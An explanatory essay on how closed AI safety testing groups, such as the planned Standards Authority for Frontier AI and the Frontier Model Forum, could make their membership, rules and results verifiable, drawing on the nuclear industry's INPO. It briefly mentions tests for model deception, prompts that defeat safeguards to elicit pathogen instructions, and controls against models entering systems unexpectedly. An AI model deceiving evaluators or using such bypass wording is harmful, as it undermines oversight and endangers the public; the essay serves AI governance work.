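# Verifiable transparency for closed AI safety testing groups

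## What closed testing groups are and what they disclose today

An AI safety testing group, sometimes called a consortium, consists of two or more AI developers that share safety tests, access to each other's models, or findings under common rules. Such groups tend to be closed, meaning that companies can join, and researchers can see the tests, only by invitation or by meeting the group's criteria. Everyone else is an outsider, including rival developers, academics, journalists, customers and citizens. Outsiders may hear that the group exists and that its tests went well, but they mostly have no way to check whether this is true. A verifiable disclosure is a published statement that outsiders can check against evidence the group does not control, or that a third party they trust has already checked.

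### Models, evaluations and access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The term has no fixed boundary, and some groups admit only developers of frontier models, so whoever defines the term also decides who may join.

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, or whether it will. An evaluator might give the model a copy of a computer network with a known vulnerability and see whether it breaks in. Or the evaluator might ask for help growing a pathogen, word the request several hundred ways, and count the refusals. The result is usually a rate, which depends on details that a headline leaves out: which version of the model was tested, which safeguards were on, how many tries it had, and who graded the answers.

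Most outside testers work through an application programming interface (API). The developer keeps the model on its own servers, and the tester's program sends it text and receives text back. This requires little work from the developer and exposes none of the model's inner workings. However, the tester sees only the answers and has to take the developer's word for which model produced them. Developers can also give deeper access, for instance to a version of the model without its safeguards, or to the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They rarely do, since anyone who copies the weights has the model.

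Competing developers have several reasons to test together. A developer that grades its own model has an interest in a good result, and its testers probably share some blind spots with the people who built it. Good tests in biology or hacking need scarce, expensive specialists, so sharing the cost helps. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on another's, so a rival's warning is useful. A common test also lets people compare results across models.

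Companies also have a commercial reason to agree on a common rule. None wants to be the only one that delays a product because of a bad result, and a common rule spreads the delay over all of them. This also makes the arrangement suspect, because agreements between competitors on when to release their products are among the things antitrust law exists to prevent. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. In September 2026, the head of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He objected to who writes the rules and who gets to take part, but did not dispute that AI needs rules.

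A testing group can restrict four things independently. It can admit only some developers as members. It can limit access to models, letting members test versions that the public never sees. It can keep the content of its tests secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model on them. It can also withhold findings, some of which would amount to instructions for an attacker. A good reason for hiding the questions does not by itself justify hiding the member list.

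### What an outsider may want to check

An outsider mainly wants to know who is in the group, what its rules are, and what its tests found. These depend on one another, as an invented example shows. Four developers, A, B, C and D, form a group that runs a test of 500 questions four times a year. The questions are kept hidden so that none of the developers can train a model on them.

Suppose the group announces that C's model answered 460 of the 500 questions safely, or 92 per cent. If the rules let a developer strike out "faulty" questions after the answers are in, and C has 30 of its 40 failures struck out, the same model scores 460 out of 470, or almost 98 per cent. Outsiders need to know the rule to interpret either figure. They also need to know who the members are and how often each must report to notice missing results. If the group has four members and each must enter one model and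 report its result every quarter, a year should yield 16 results. An outsider who knows this and counts only 13 on the group's website has reason to ask about the other three.

Each of these statements can come in one of three grades:

- **Stated.** The group says so, and an outsider has its word and nothing else. The 92 per cent on the example group's website is of this grade.
- **Checked by a third party.** Somebody outside the group has seen the private material and vouches for the statement. An audit firm might go through the 500 questions and C's answers and sign that 460 is the right count. The outsider now has to trust the audit firm, and will want to know who pays it and what it was free to look at.
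- **Checkable by anyone.** The evidence is public and an outsider can repeat the check without asking permission. Anyone can save a dated copy of the group's rules, for example, and compare it with next year's.

Each statement is graded separately, so a group's member list can easily have a different grade from its results. A high grade can also cover less than it seems to. For example, an outsider can compare two copies of the group's rules to check whether the text has changed, but whether the group follows those rules is a separate statement and probably harder to check.

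### Two earlier proposals

The idea that AI developers should make statements of the second and third grade goes back at least to 2020, when Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and a large group of co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. The paper noted that developers had published many ethical principles that outsiders couldn't hold them to. It called instead for verifiable claims, meaning claims precise enough to be false, for which people can offer evidence and argument. It described ten mechanisms that could supply the evidence, including institutional ones such as third-party audits and incident sharing, software ones such as audit trails, and hardware ones such as secure chips. Most of the tools a testing group could use today appear there in an early form. However, the paper dealt mainly with a single developer's claims about its own systems, and a group also raises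 the question of who belongs to it.

In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023), Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed a consortium of AI developers and independent risk evaluators to coordinate evaluations. They saw too few kinds of evaluator, misdirected effort, and bad incentives. Including independent evaluators matters for disclosure because an evaluator that doesn't sell models has less to lose from an unflattering result.

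### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The most ambitious current plan comes from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which intend to found a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (24 September 2026), on which most other accounts rely, reports that the companies plan to do this on their own, without government oversight, and hope to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

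A contributor to the legal-policy site Lawfare suggested something like this structure in April 2026, and Google adopted it in a policy framework in June. OpenAI traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, but he did not publish his plan until 14 July, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind, the Google AI laboratory he co-founded. All of them take the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes FINRA as an industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency.

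*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Hassabis, outlines a plan in which a standards body would choose a set of benchmarks and thresholds. A model that crossed the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its maker would become a "Frontier Lab". Frontier Labs would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. It would renew the tests perhaps every quarter, at first writing them in consultation with the labs and later building its own held-out tests, which the labs wouldn't see. Once the procedure had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Industry would provide most of the funding. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led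 global AI watchdog* (2026), he described a board with a majority of independent members.

Membership is fairly easy to check under this design. Any organisation that builds a good enough model gets in, whatever its country and whether or not it releases the weights, so an outsider who knows the benchmarks and the scores can work out who should be a member. The essay offers much less transparency about results. It encourages laboratories to publish model cards, documents that describe a model and its tests, but has no rule about publishing the standards body's own findings.

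Nguyen and colleagues note that in July the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李's Chinese summary for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed new oversight, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The companies were already in talks, which The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dates to before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination. OpenAI confirmed the talks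 on 15 September.

The comparison with FINRA is weaker than it sounds. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties, and brokers that deal with the public generally have to join. A body with no government oversight and voluntary membership is closer to a trade association, so outsiders have more reason to want its statements in a form they can check.

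李 lists four functions under discussion. SAFA would support third-party testing of models before release, write the rules by which developers report safety and security incidents, spell out what the companies' earlier voluntary pledges require in practice, and certify independent auditors. The article doesn't say who would receive the incident reports. It is undecided whether SAFA would also test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some people in the working group doubt that it has the resources. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) also mentions industry concerns about the centre's expertise and funding. The two bodies' division of work is undecided, and Stan notes that the plan has not set out any enforcement powers.

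The membership rules are also undecided. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, and the first round will probably not cover Meta or many developers of open-source models (models that anyone may download and run). They could come under its standards later if their models reach the threshold. Being left out of the first evaluation spares a developer a burden, but the critics whom 李 reports fear a barrier to entry that denies open-source competitors a say in the standards. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, so if Meta were missing from a future member list, an outsider could not tell from the list alone whether it had declined to join or the others had kept it out.

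Nearly all of this comes from unnamed people who spoke to one publication. Apart from OpenAI's confirmation of the talks, little about SAFA meets even the lowest grade, a statement by the group itself. Later accounts differ on whether the companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, to be chief executive. ETV Bharat says they did, while 李 says only that he is on a list of names, some of whom nobody had formally contacted. The list also includes Paul Christiano as a possible scientific adviser. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a connection that would merit outside attention if he took the post. One person who had worked with an earlier industry body was sceptical of SAFA and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another institution.

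### October to December 2026

As of early December 2026, none of the three companies appears to have confirmed that SAFA has started. Other promises made in the autumn overlap with SAFA's planned functions, but even together they are not equivalent to it.

In September six companies (Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement about their internal controls. After a meeting on 3 December the White House gave dates for it, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. By 31 December they are also to announce a timetable for technical controls that keep models from entering systems in unexpected ways. Outsiders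 can at least check whether a company makes an announcement by the deadline. The accord doesn't make the six a testing group, because it covers only what each company does internally.

The Paris call for AI safety and security, from November, comes closer to shared testing. Ten AI companies and six governments signed it, and the companies pledged to permit some independent testing of their models and to disclose capabilities and risks. Cohere signed two months after the "cartel" remark. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, but Google did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, which says it is unclear how the pledges will be enforced.

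According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), Hassabis, one of the people behind the plan, gave up running Google's AI efforts in August, now chairs Google DeepMind and says he will spend more time on policy. At the end of November, Amodei (2026), who is also behind the plan, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators with employee-like access inside each developer. He says Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators. Such a law would leave a private standards body with less to decide.

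### What five groups disclose

Four other arrangements are running or have run. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations early access to a model that is unusually good at finding security holes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) convenes a large consortium on AI safety and measurement.

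| Group | Members | Rules | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Public list of member companies | Public entry criteria; a description of its agreement on sharing information | Reports on testing methods, without scores for named models |
| SAFA (planned) | Three founders; membership undecided | None yet; press reports of likely functions | None yet |
| OpenAI–Anthropic cross-testing | Both companies | Each company's description of the set-up | A report by each on the other's models |
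| Project Glasswing | Names of the launch partners; not of every participant | Anthropic's outline of the terms | Anthropic's accounts of security holes in software, with details held back until repair |
| NIST consortium | Public list | Public notice on how to join; members sign a research agreement with NIST | Guidance documents, without scores for named models |

Almost every cell in the table has the first grade. An outsider with an API account could repeat parts of the OpenAI–Anthropic exercise, since the models were sold publicly, but could not repeat it exactly because each company had relaxed some safeguards for the other.

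Of the five, only that exercise consists of developers testing one another's models in the strict sense, and it had two participants. The Frontier Model Forum fits the wider definition because its members share findings, though it doesn't run a joint test. SAFA may take on testing or may only write standards. Project Glasswing differs because one developer lends out a model and the partners examine their own software, not the model. The NIST consortium has a government agency at its centre, and its members include universities and civil-society groups, many of which have no frontier model to test.

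## Deciding what must stay closed, and for how long

Outsiders are better off if a testing group publishes by default than if it declares everything confidential and then releases whatever looks harmless. Publishing by default means keeping an item closed only when someone can name both the harm that publishing it would cause and the event that will end that harm. Developers restrict access for five main reasons, and each requires hiding something different.

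### What each aim requires

Some findings would help an attacker. Suppose testers in the example group find a prompt that gets three of the four members' models to give instructions for growing a pathogen. The prompt and the instructions have to stay hidden, but the group can still publish the date of the discovery, how serious the flaw is and how many models have it. Once the members have repaired their models and other developers have had time to check theirs, the prompt loses most of its danger. The instructions stay dangerous because repairing the models doesn't make the pathogen less harmful. The prompt may also still work on models that people have already downloaded, since the developers can't recall those copies to repair them.

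To keep test questions out of training data, the group has to hide only their wording and the expected answers. It can publish the number of questions, their subjects, the grading instructions and a few sample questions that it will never use in the test. Once the group retires a question, this reason for secrecy no longer applies. But a retired question about pathogens may still be dangerous to publish, so the group should record its reason for keeping each item secret instead of marking the whole test "confidential".

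Protecting a model's weights justifies strict control over computers and staff, but it justifies withholding very little information about the tests. A tester can work through an API without holding the weights, and nobody can rebuild a model from the number of questions it failed. Trade secrets justify withholding more, including training methods, costs and planned release dates. A release date stops being secret on the day of release, while a training method may stay valuable until competitors work it out.

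Members also want to admit failures to one another without the press reporting them. An engineer who tells the group that her team skipped a check needs some assurance that her name will stay private. The group has to keep confidential who said what, along with drafts and tentative suspicions. It can publish the fault once the developer has fixed it and permanently withhold the engineer's name.

The group can also use access as a reward, giving early warnings and shared findings only to developers that behave safely. It then has to make the conditions public, since a developer can't aim for a standard it hasn't seen. This works badly for urgent warnings. If E, a developer outside the group, has the same flaw as the three members, withholding the warning punishes E's users for E's conduct and looks a lot like shutting out a rival. So the group should lift this restriction as soon as it knows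 that somebody outside is in danger.

### Separating a secret from the facts around it

Most of these items mix something dangerous with something harmless, and a group that can only publish or withhold whole documents will probably withhold them. Andrew Trask and colleagues worked on this problem in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). Structured transparency means arranging a flow of information so that each party learns what it needs and as little else as possible. The paper divides the task into five parts and explains them with a letter:

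- Input privacy is the envelope, which stops other people from reading the contents.
- Output privacy means leaving sensitive details out of the letter itself.
- Input verification is the signature.
- Output verification is a wax seal, which assures the recipient that nobody has tampered with the letter.
- Flow governance concerns who can change the arrangement. In the analogy, the letter travels in a safe, and only the recipient knows the combination.

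When the example group tests C's model, input privacy means C never sees the 500 questions and the group never sees C's weights. Output privacy means the published score reveals neither the questions nor the weights. Input verification would show that C submitted the model it sells and that the group used the questions it had chosen beforehand. Output verification would show that 460 is the right count. Flow governance would determine whether C could block publication of the score.

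Privacy makes verification harder, as the paper acknowledges, because outsiders can't easily check what they can't see. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies the idea to AI and argues that the tools let small organisations audit information they can't access themselves. If that works, a group could keep information secret and still have it checked. The framework helps a group enforce the flow of information it has chosen, but doesn't settle who ought to learn C's score.

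### The exception in the 2024 pledges

Developers have already accepted a general rule on what may stay closed. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined later. The companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other pledges, except where openness would create danger or expose business secrets and the harm would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. Even then, they should give the fuller details to trusted actors, such as their home governments, where appropriate.

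The exception calls for weighing, so a company can't rely on it just by saying that something is commercially sensitive. However, the company does the weighing, and outsiders can't repeat it because they don't know what was weighed. If the company listed the withheld items with a reason for each, outsiders could at least see how often it relies on the exception and which half it uses.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, tries to apply the exception item by item. He takes eight kinds of information a company could disclose before training a frontier model and asks whether each should go to the public or only to trusted actors. He doesn't expect disclosure to burden companies much, because they already have all of this information.

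Belfield's answers are clearest on security and evaluators. A company can say publicly whether its security is good enough to meet its pledges, and give the government the details of its guards, staff checks and computer defences. It can also publish which internal teams and outside bodies will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks. Belfield doubts that companies would call this commercially sensitive, since they already publish such information after training. He wants them to disclose enough of their plan for monitoring the model during training to reassure the public, without exposing weak points. Disclosing the data centre's location might help an attacker, but he points out that the largest sites are getting hard to hide and that satellite images often show their power supply.

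For the other four (training dates, computing power, training data and expected capabilities), he sets out the costs and benefits and says that somebody must weigh them. Companies are most likely to fight over these items, so a rule would be most useful here, but the proposal leaves them undecided. He does give a good argument for publishing them together. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's computing power, its data and its performance. If a company publishes all the figures, outsiders can check whether they fit these relationships and question any that don't.

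Belfield also says that giving sensitive commercial information to the public or a government shouldn't raise antitrust concerns, but giving it privately to selected competitors may. This matters more for a group than for a single company. If A has already told B, C and D when it will release its next model, it can hardly claim to be hiding the date from the public to protect itself from competitors. A third party that schedules the tests could hold every member's release dates without passing them on.

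### Confidential grades in the nuclear industry

The American nuclear industry has run a closed safety group, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), since December 1979, nine months after the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant. Utilities fund the non-profit, and their chief executives make up most of its board. INPO inspects the utilities' plants alongside the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry.

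At that time INPO inspected each of 66 sites every two years. A team of about 20 people, many of them on loan from other utilities, spent two weeks at the site and several more weeks on preparation and write-up. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president told the 26 chief executives every site's grade in a private room. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown, though no site had received one since the late 1980s. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, and INPO named and congratulated only those sites at a larger dinner.

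Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that insures the plants, also sees the grades. It charges less for sites with top grades and would probably stop covering a utility that left INPO. The National Commission says the insurer could look at the ratings in INPO's office but received no copies. In its part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, INPO says the insurer gets copies of the evaluation reports.

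The regulator has more limited access. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, reported in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports on their plants but couldn't keep or copy them, or use them as a basis for regulatory action. INPO now says that if it learns of a breach of federal rules, it makes sure somebody reports it to the NRC.

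These pressures worked together at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, and its concerns led the NRC to order a shutdown. When the utility submitted a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO's private criticism eventually led to their removal, but this took more than three years and required a regulator with the power to close the plant.

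The industry's record improved a great deal. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island, and more than 90 per cent three decades later. Automatic emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. The National Commission concluded that INPO appears to have helped. It's hard to say how much, because the NRC and the insurers were inspecting the same plants at the same time, and there was no comparable group of plants without INPO. Running time is also an odd measure of safety, since a utility can raise it by putting off repairs.

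Something like that seems to have happened at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where leaking boric acid ate a football-sized hole through the top of a reactor. Schaefer (2002) reports in *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* that INPO confidentially warned utilities that the root cause, putting production ahead of safety, could be a wider problem in the industry. The public learned of the warning because somebody leaked it to the New York Times.

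### Testing both cases

INPO's officials told GAO that their reports should stay confidential because the reports concentrate on shortcomings against a standard well above the legal minimum, so a good plant can look bad in print. They also said that staff would talk less openly if the reports were public. In their view, a utility that had to defend itself in public would aim to satisfy the rules instead of trying to exceed them, and INPO would turn into a second regulator. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) similarly warns that sharing between AI companies quickly loses its value if they fear that it will expose them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Under an agreement from March 2025, the Forum's members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities with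 each other, and may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum says that the agreement led to concrete improvements in its first year, but gives no example.

Those who want openness argue that private warnings can displace public ones. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already alerted the industry. The NRC published about 90 notices a year, so these cases were a small share, but each concerned a possible safety problem that the public might not have heard of. One was about badly adjusted relief valves at three plants. A federal court had also ruled in 1990 that the NRC could refuse Freedom of Information Act requests for INPO's reports on such events. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had sent a warning.

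Critics also complain that nobody can tell whether the private inspectors and the public regulator agree. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reports that the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group, compared confidential INPO reports from 1992 and 1993 with the NRC's public ones. The group said the NRC had noted fewer than half of INPO's findings, and only 13 of 35 problems with training. The NRC replied that INPO looks beyond safety and so naturally finds more. The newspaper could not confirm that the INPO reports were genuine. If they had been public, the dispute might have been easy to settle.

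The candour argument is strong for what people say in a review, but weaker for the facts of the case. American nuclear utilities have to report significant events at their plants to the NRC, which makes those reports public, while INPO's analysis of the same events stays private. Utilities kept cooperating with INPO under this arrangement. This doesn't show that publishing grades would be harmless, because INPO has never routinely published its own. The fear that companies would argue about their grades instead of learning from them seems reasonable. But an inspector's grade depends heavily on what the staff are willing to tell him, while a score on a hidden test depends much less on anyone's candour because it is based on the model's answers.

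Those who saw INPO's secret grades could also act on them. Chief executives lent staff to a weak plant, the insurer charged more, and in serious cases the regulator could step in. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would start without government oversight, and nobody has reported a role for an insurer. If only competing developers saw its results, they would have fewer ways to act on a bad result. They would also be more guarded than the utilities. The National Commission expected oil companies to be reluctant to open their varied technology to competitors, and AI developers are probably more like oil companies than utilities in this respect. Even INPO's members don't exchange data on power markets, according to the NRC's report.

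Complete openness fails most clearly when a vulnerability hasn't been fixed. If the example group reports that C's model failed most of the hacking questions, attackers learn where to try first, even if they can't see the questions. C should get time to make repairs before the score is published. But if the score stays secret until C has finished, a slow repair keeps a bad result hidden, so the group needs a deadline that C can't move. With a 90-day limit, for instance, the group would publish the score on the 90th day whether or not C was ready, and would keep the wording of the questions closed for longer.

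Removing names also hides little in a small group. INPO deletes the plant's name before it posts a lesson on its private website, which gives some cover among 66 sites but would give almost none among four developers. Suppose the example group publishes only an average of 95 per cent, which means 1,900 safe answers out of 2,000. If A, B and D announce their own scores of 480, 485 and 475, anyone can subtract them from 1,900 and find that C scored 460. The group might as well publish all four scores after the same delay.

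A lot of secrecy doesn't involve any of these conflicts. Publishing the entry criteria, the grading rules, the evaluators' names or the number of tests doesn't help an attacker or expose an engineer. A member may prefer to keep these private because they make a bad result easier to notice, but that only benefits the member. Blanket procedures can also keep harmless information private. The Forum says in its *AI-Cyber Workstream* that experts review all its material on AI and cyber threats before publication, because some of it could create security risks. That is sensible for a description of an attack, but the review should be short for a list of the topics a test covers, and a published time limit would keep it from delaying publication indefinitely.

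### Sorting the example group's material

The table applies these reasons to the example group. "Third party only" means an independent checker sees the material and the other members don't. Weights aren't in the table because they stay with the developer that owns them.

| Item | Who sees it | Reason | When this changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members, entry criteria and rules | Public now | They reveal no test or flaw, and outsiders need them to interpret a score | No restriction to lift |
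| Number of questions, subjects and grading instructions | Public now | They don't reveal the questions | No restriction to lift |
| Evaluators' names, access and time allowed | Public now | Companies commonly publish this later anyway | No restriction to lift |
| Number of tests started each quarter | Public now | It reveals no question, and lets outsiders notice missing results | No restriction to lift |
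| Each model's score | Public later | The developer needs time for urgent repairs | After 90 days, repaired or not |
| Wording of current questions | Third party only | Developers could train on them | Public when the group retires them, if harmless |
| Questions or answers that would help build a weapon | Third party only | The danger outlasts the test | Yearly review; perhaps never |
| Planned release dates | Third party only | Rivals could use them, and sharing them may raise antitrust problems | On release |
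| Details of each developer's security | Third party only | They would help a thief; the public gets a statement on whether security is adequate | When the developer replaces the measures |
| Wording that defeats current safeguards | Members only, plus any outside developer at risk | Members need it for repairs, and attackers could use it | Public after repair, if no widely used model remains exposed |
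| Staff accounts of mistakes | Members only | People need to speak freely | The fault and the repair become public; names don't |

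## Naming the members, the applicants and the refused

A membership register is a dated public record of who has joined a testing group, who has applied, whom the group has turned away and who has left. Groups often publish something shorter, such as a row of company logos. Logos don't show when a company joined or what it gets to see.

### What goes in the register

Each entry starts with a legal name, because one brand can cover several companies. If C joins the example group but sells its model through a subsidiary, the group's rules may not bind the subsidiary. The joining date matters because a developer that joined in July owes two quarterly results for that year, not four.

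The entry should then give the member's level of access, since some members might see every shared finding and others only the scores of their own models. It should also give the criterion the member met and the evidence for it. The evidence should be something anyone can look up, such as a safety policy that C published on 3 March, rather than a statement like "C shares our values".

Members may pay the group, and the group may give its members free use of a model or computers. An outsider will read a good score differently after learning that the developer pays most of the group's budget.

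Customers may take a published refusal as proof that the applicant's models are unsafe, even if the applicant only missed a deadline. The group can publish the date and the criterion that the applicant failed, and add the name if the applicant agrees. It shouldn't make applicants promise to keep refusals secret. It also needs a time limit, say 60 days, after which an unanswered application counts as a refusal. Otherwise, it could leave a rival's application unanswered for years and still truthfully report no refusals.

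The register should keep suspensions and exits permanently. A developer that expects a bad score could resign just before the group publishes it, so a former member's entry should list the tests it had begun before leaving.

At the end of its first year, the example group's register might look like this:

| Party | Status | Access | Criterion and evidence | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Member from 10 January | All shared findings | Model above the capability threshold; public safety policy | Paid $3 million |
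| B | Member from 10 January | All shared findings | As for A | Paid $1 million |
| C | Member from 10 January | All shared findings | As for A | Paid $500,000 |
| D | Member from 10 January; suspended 1 September to 15 October for a late report | All shared findings, except while suspended | As for A | Paid $500,000 |
| E | Applied 2 June; refused 20 July; appeal pending | None | Failed: no public safety policy | None |
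| Sealed member | Member from 1 July | Scores of its own models | Known to the regulator | None |

An outsider can see that A pays 60 per cent of the budget. There should be 18 results to look for, covering four members for four quarters and one member for two. D's models stayed in the tests during the suspension, because stopping the tests would suit a developer with something to hide.

### How an outsider checks it

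A register that the group writes alone is only a stated disclosure. Three additions make it harder to falsify.

Each member can publish a signed statement on its own website giving its date of entry, its access and what it paid. An outsider can compare this statement with the register to catch a group that claims a prestigious member it doesn't have, or a company that advertises a membership it has lost. Comparing the two won't reveal a membership that both sides want to hide.

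The group can also publish totals that have to add up. Suppose the register lists five applications: one admitted, one refused, two pending and one withdrawn. If two companies then announce that the group refused them, the register is wrong. If the number of pending applications grows every quarter while membership stays at five, the group has probably stopped admitting members without announcing it.

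Finally, E needs to be able to appeal to a body of people whom the members don't employ. That body should see the evidence behind the refusal, rule by a fixed date and publish the ruling. This gives the refusal the middle grade, a check by a third party. If the body upholds every refusal, the applications may be weak or the body may be under the members' influence, and an outsider can only tell which from the body's reasons.

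None of this works well for an invitation-only group. Nobody can apply, so even an accurate register shows no refusals. Such a group should at least publish how it chooses whom to invite, and let organisations ask for an invitation so that it can record their requests.

### Names that have to stay secret

Some members have a good reason to stay off a public list. If a group gives water companies a tool for finding security holes, a full list shows attackers which companies are using it and, by elimination, which aren't. But it is rarely dangerous to publish how many such members there are, or their sector if it is large.

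The group can publish a hash commitment for each secret entry, a short code that doesn't reveal the entry but exposes any later change to it. Company names are easy to guess, however, so anyone could run the names of the world's AI developers through the same calculation and see which code matches. To prevent this, the group adds a long random number to each entry before computing the code, and gives the member a copy of the number.

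In the example group, the sealed member is F, which builds models for a defence ministry. The register shows one code for F, and outsiders can count the codes. A regulator receives F's entry and random number, recalculates the code and checks that it matches the one in the register. If the group later falsely claims that F joined in October, or replaces F with another company, the code will no longer match. F can also prove its membership to anyone it chooses by sharing the entry and the number. Giving each sealed member its own code is better than using one code for the whole list, because the group can then reveal one entry without revealing the rest.

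The codes can't show whether the group has left a member off the list or added companies that don't exist to look bigger. The regulator has to compare the entries with other records, such as the group's bank statements and the accounts that have logged in to its systems. Each sealed entry should also carry a date on which the group either publishes the name or renews the secrecy and explains why.

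### What two existing lists leave out

Unlike many groups, the Frontier Model Forum publishes its entry criteria, of which there are three. An applicant must provide evidence that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a safety record, which means publicly acknowledging the risks, publishing guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, supporting outside research, and having review processes that may delay or suspend a model's deployment. It must also take part in the Forum's work and support it financially for at least three years.

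An outsider can check some of these criteria, such as whether a company has published its guidelines. But applicants give their evidence of capability and internal review to the Forum, which doesn't publish it alongside the criteria. The financial requirement, three years of support, has no published amount. It may be trivial for Microsoft but prohibitive for a university laboratory, and outsiders can't tell which developers it deters. The membership page gives an email address for enquiries but no list of refused applicants or route of appeal.

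In June 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their dates of entry can be found with some searching. For example, the Forum announced on 20 May 2024 that Amazon and Meta had joined the four founders. It is less clear what each member can see. Felstead (2025) remarks in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that very few details are public about how the members share information.

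NIST published the full list of first members of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which it convened in 2024. The list has about 225 entries, with hardly anything beside the names. NIST marked five members as provisional, including Stability AI and Thomson Reuters, without explaining on the list what "provisional" meant. Humane Intelligence appears twice, once among the Bs and once among the Hs. Beckman Coulter appears among the Ds, perhaps because somebody first filed it under its parent company, Danaher. These small errors make the member count slightly uncertain, and giving each member's legal name and an entry number would have prevented them.

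The list still lets readers see that the leading developers sat alongside banks, unions, universities and civil-rights groups, and readers can ask any of these organizations to confirm its membership. But a list of members alone doesn't show why some organizations, such as Elon Musk's company xAI, are absent.

| Field | Frontier Model Forum | NIST consortium, 2024 | Project Glasswing |
|---|---|---|---|
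| Names | All members | All members | 12 launch partners; IBM announced its own entry |
| Date of entry | In news posts | One date for the first cohort | By cohort |
| Level of access | General description | Not on the list | General description; access tiers since October 2026 |
| Criterion met, per member | Criteria public, evidence private | Not on the list | Sector and importance, for the group as a whole |
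| Money | Three years of support, no amount | Not on the list | Total value of free use, not split by member |
| Refusals | None published | None published | None published |

### Project Glasswing's 200 members

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 and lent out Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit security holes. It decided not to release the model generally, but wanted defenders to have this ability before attackers got something similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three of the model's finds. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux to take full control of a machine.

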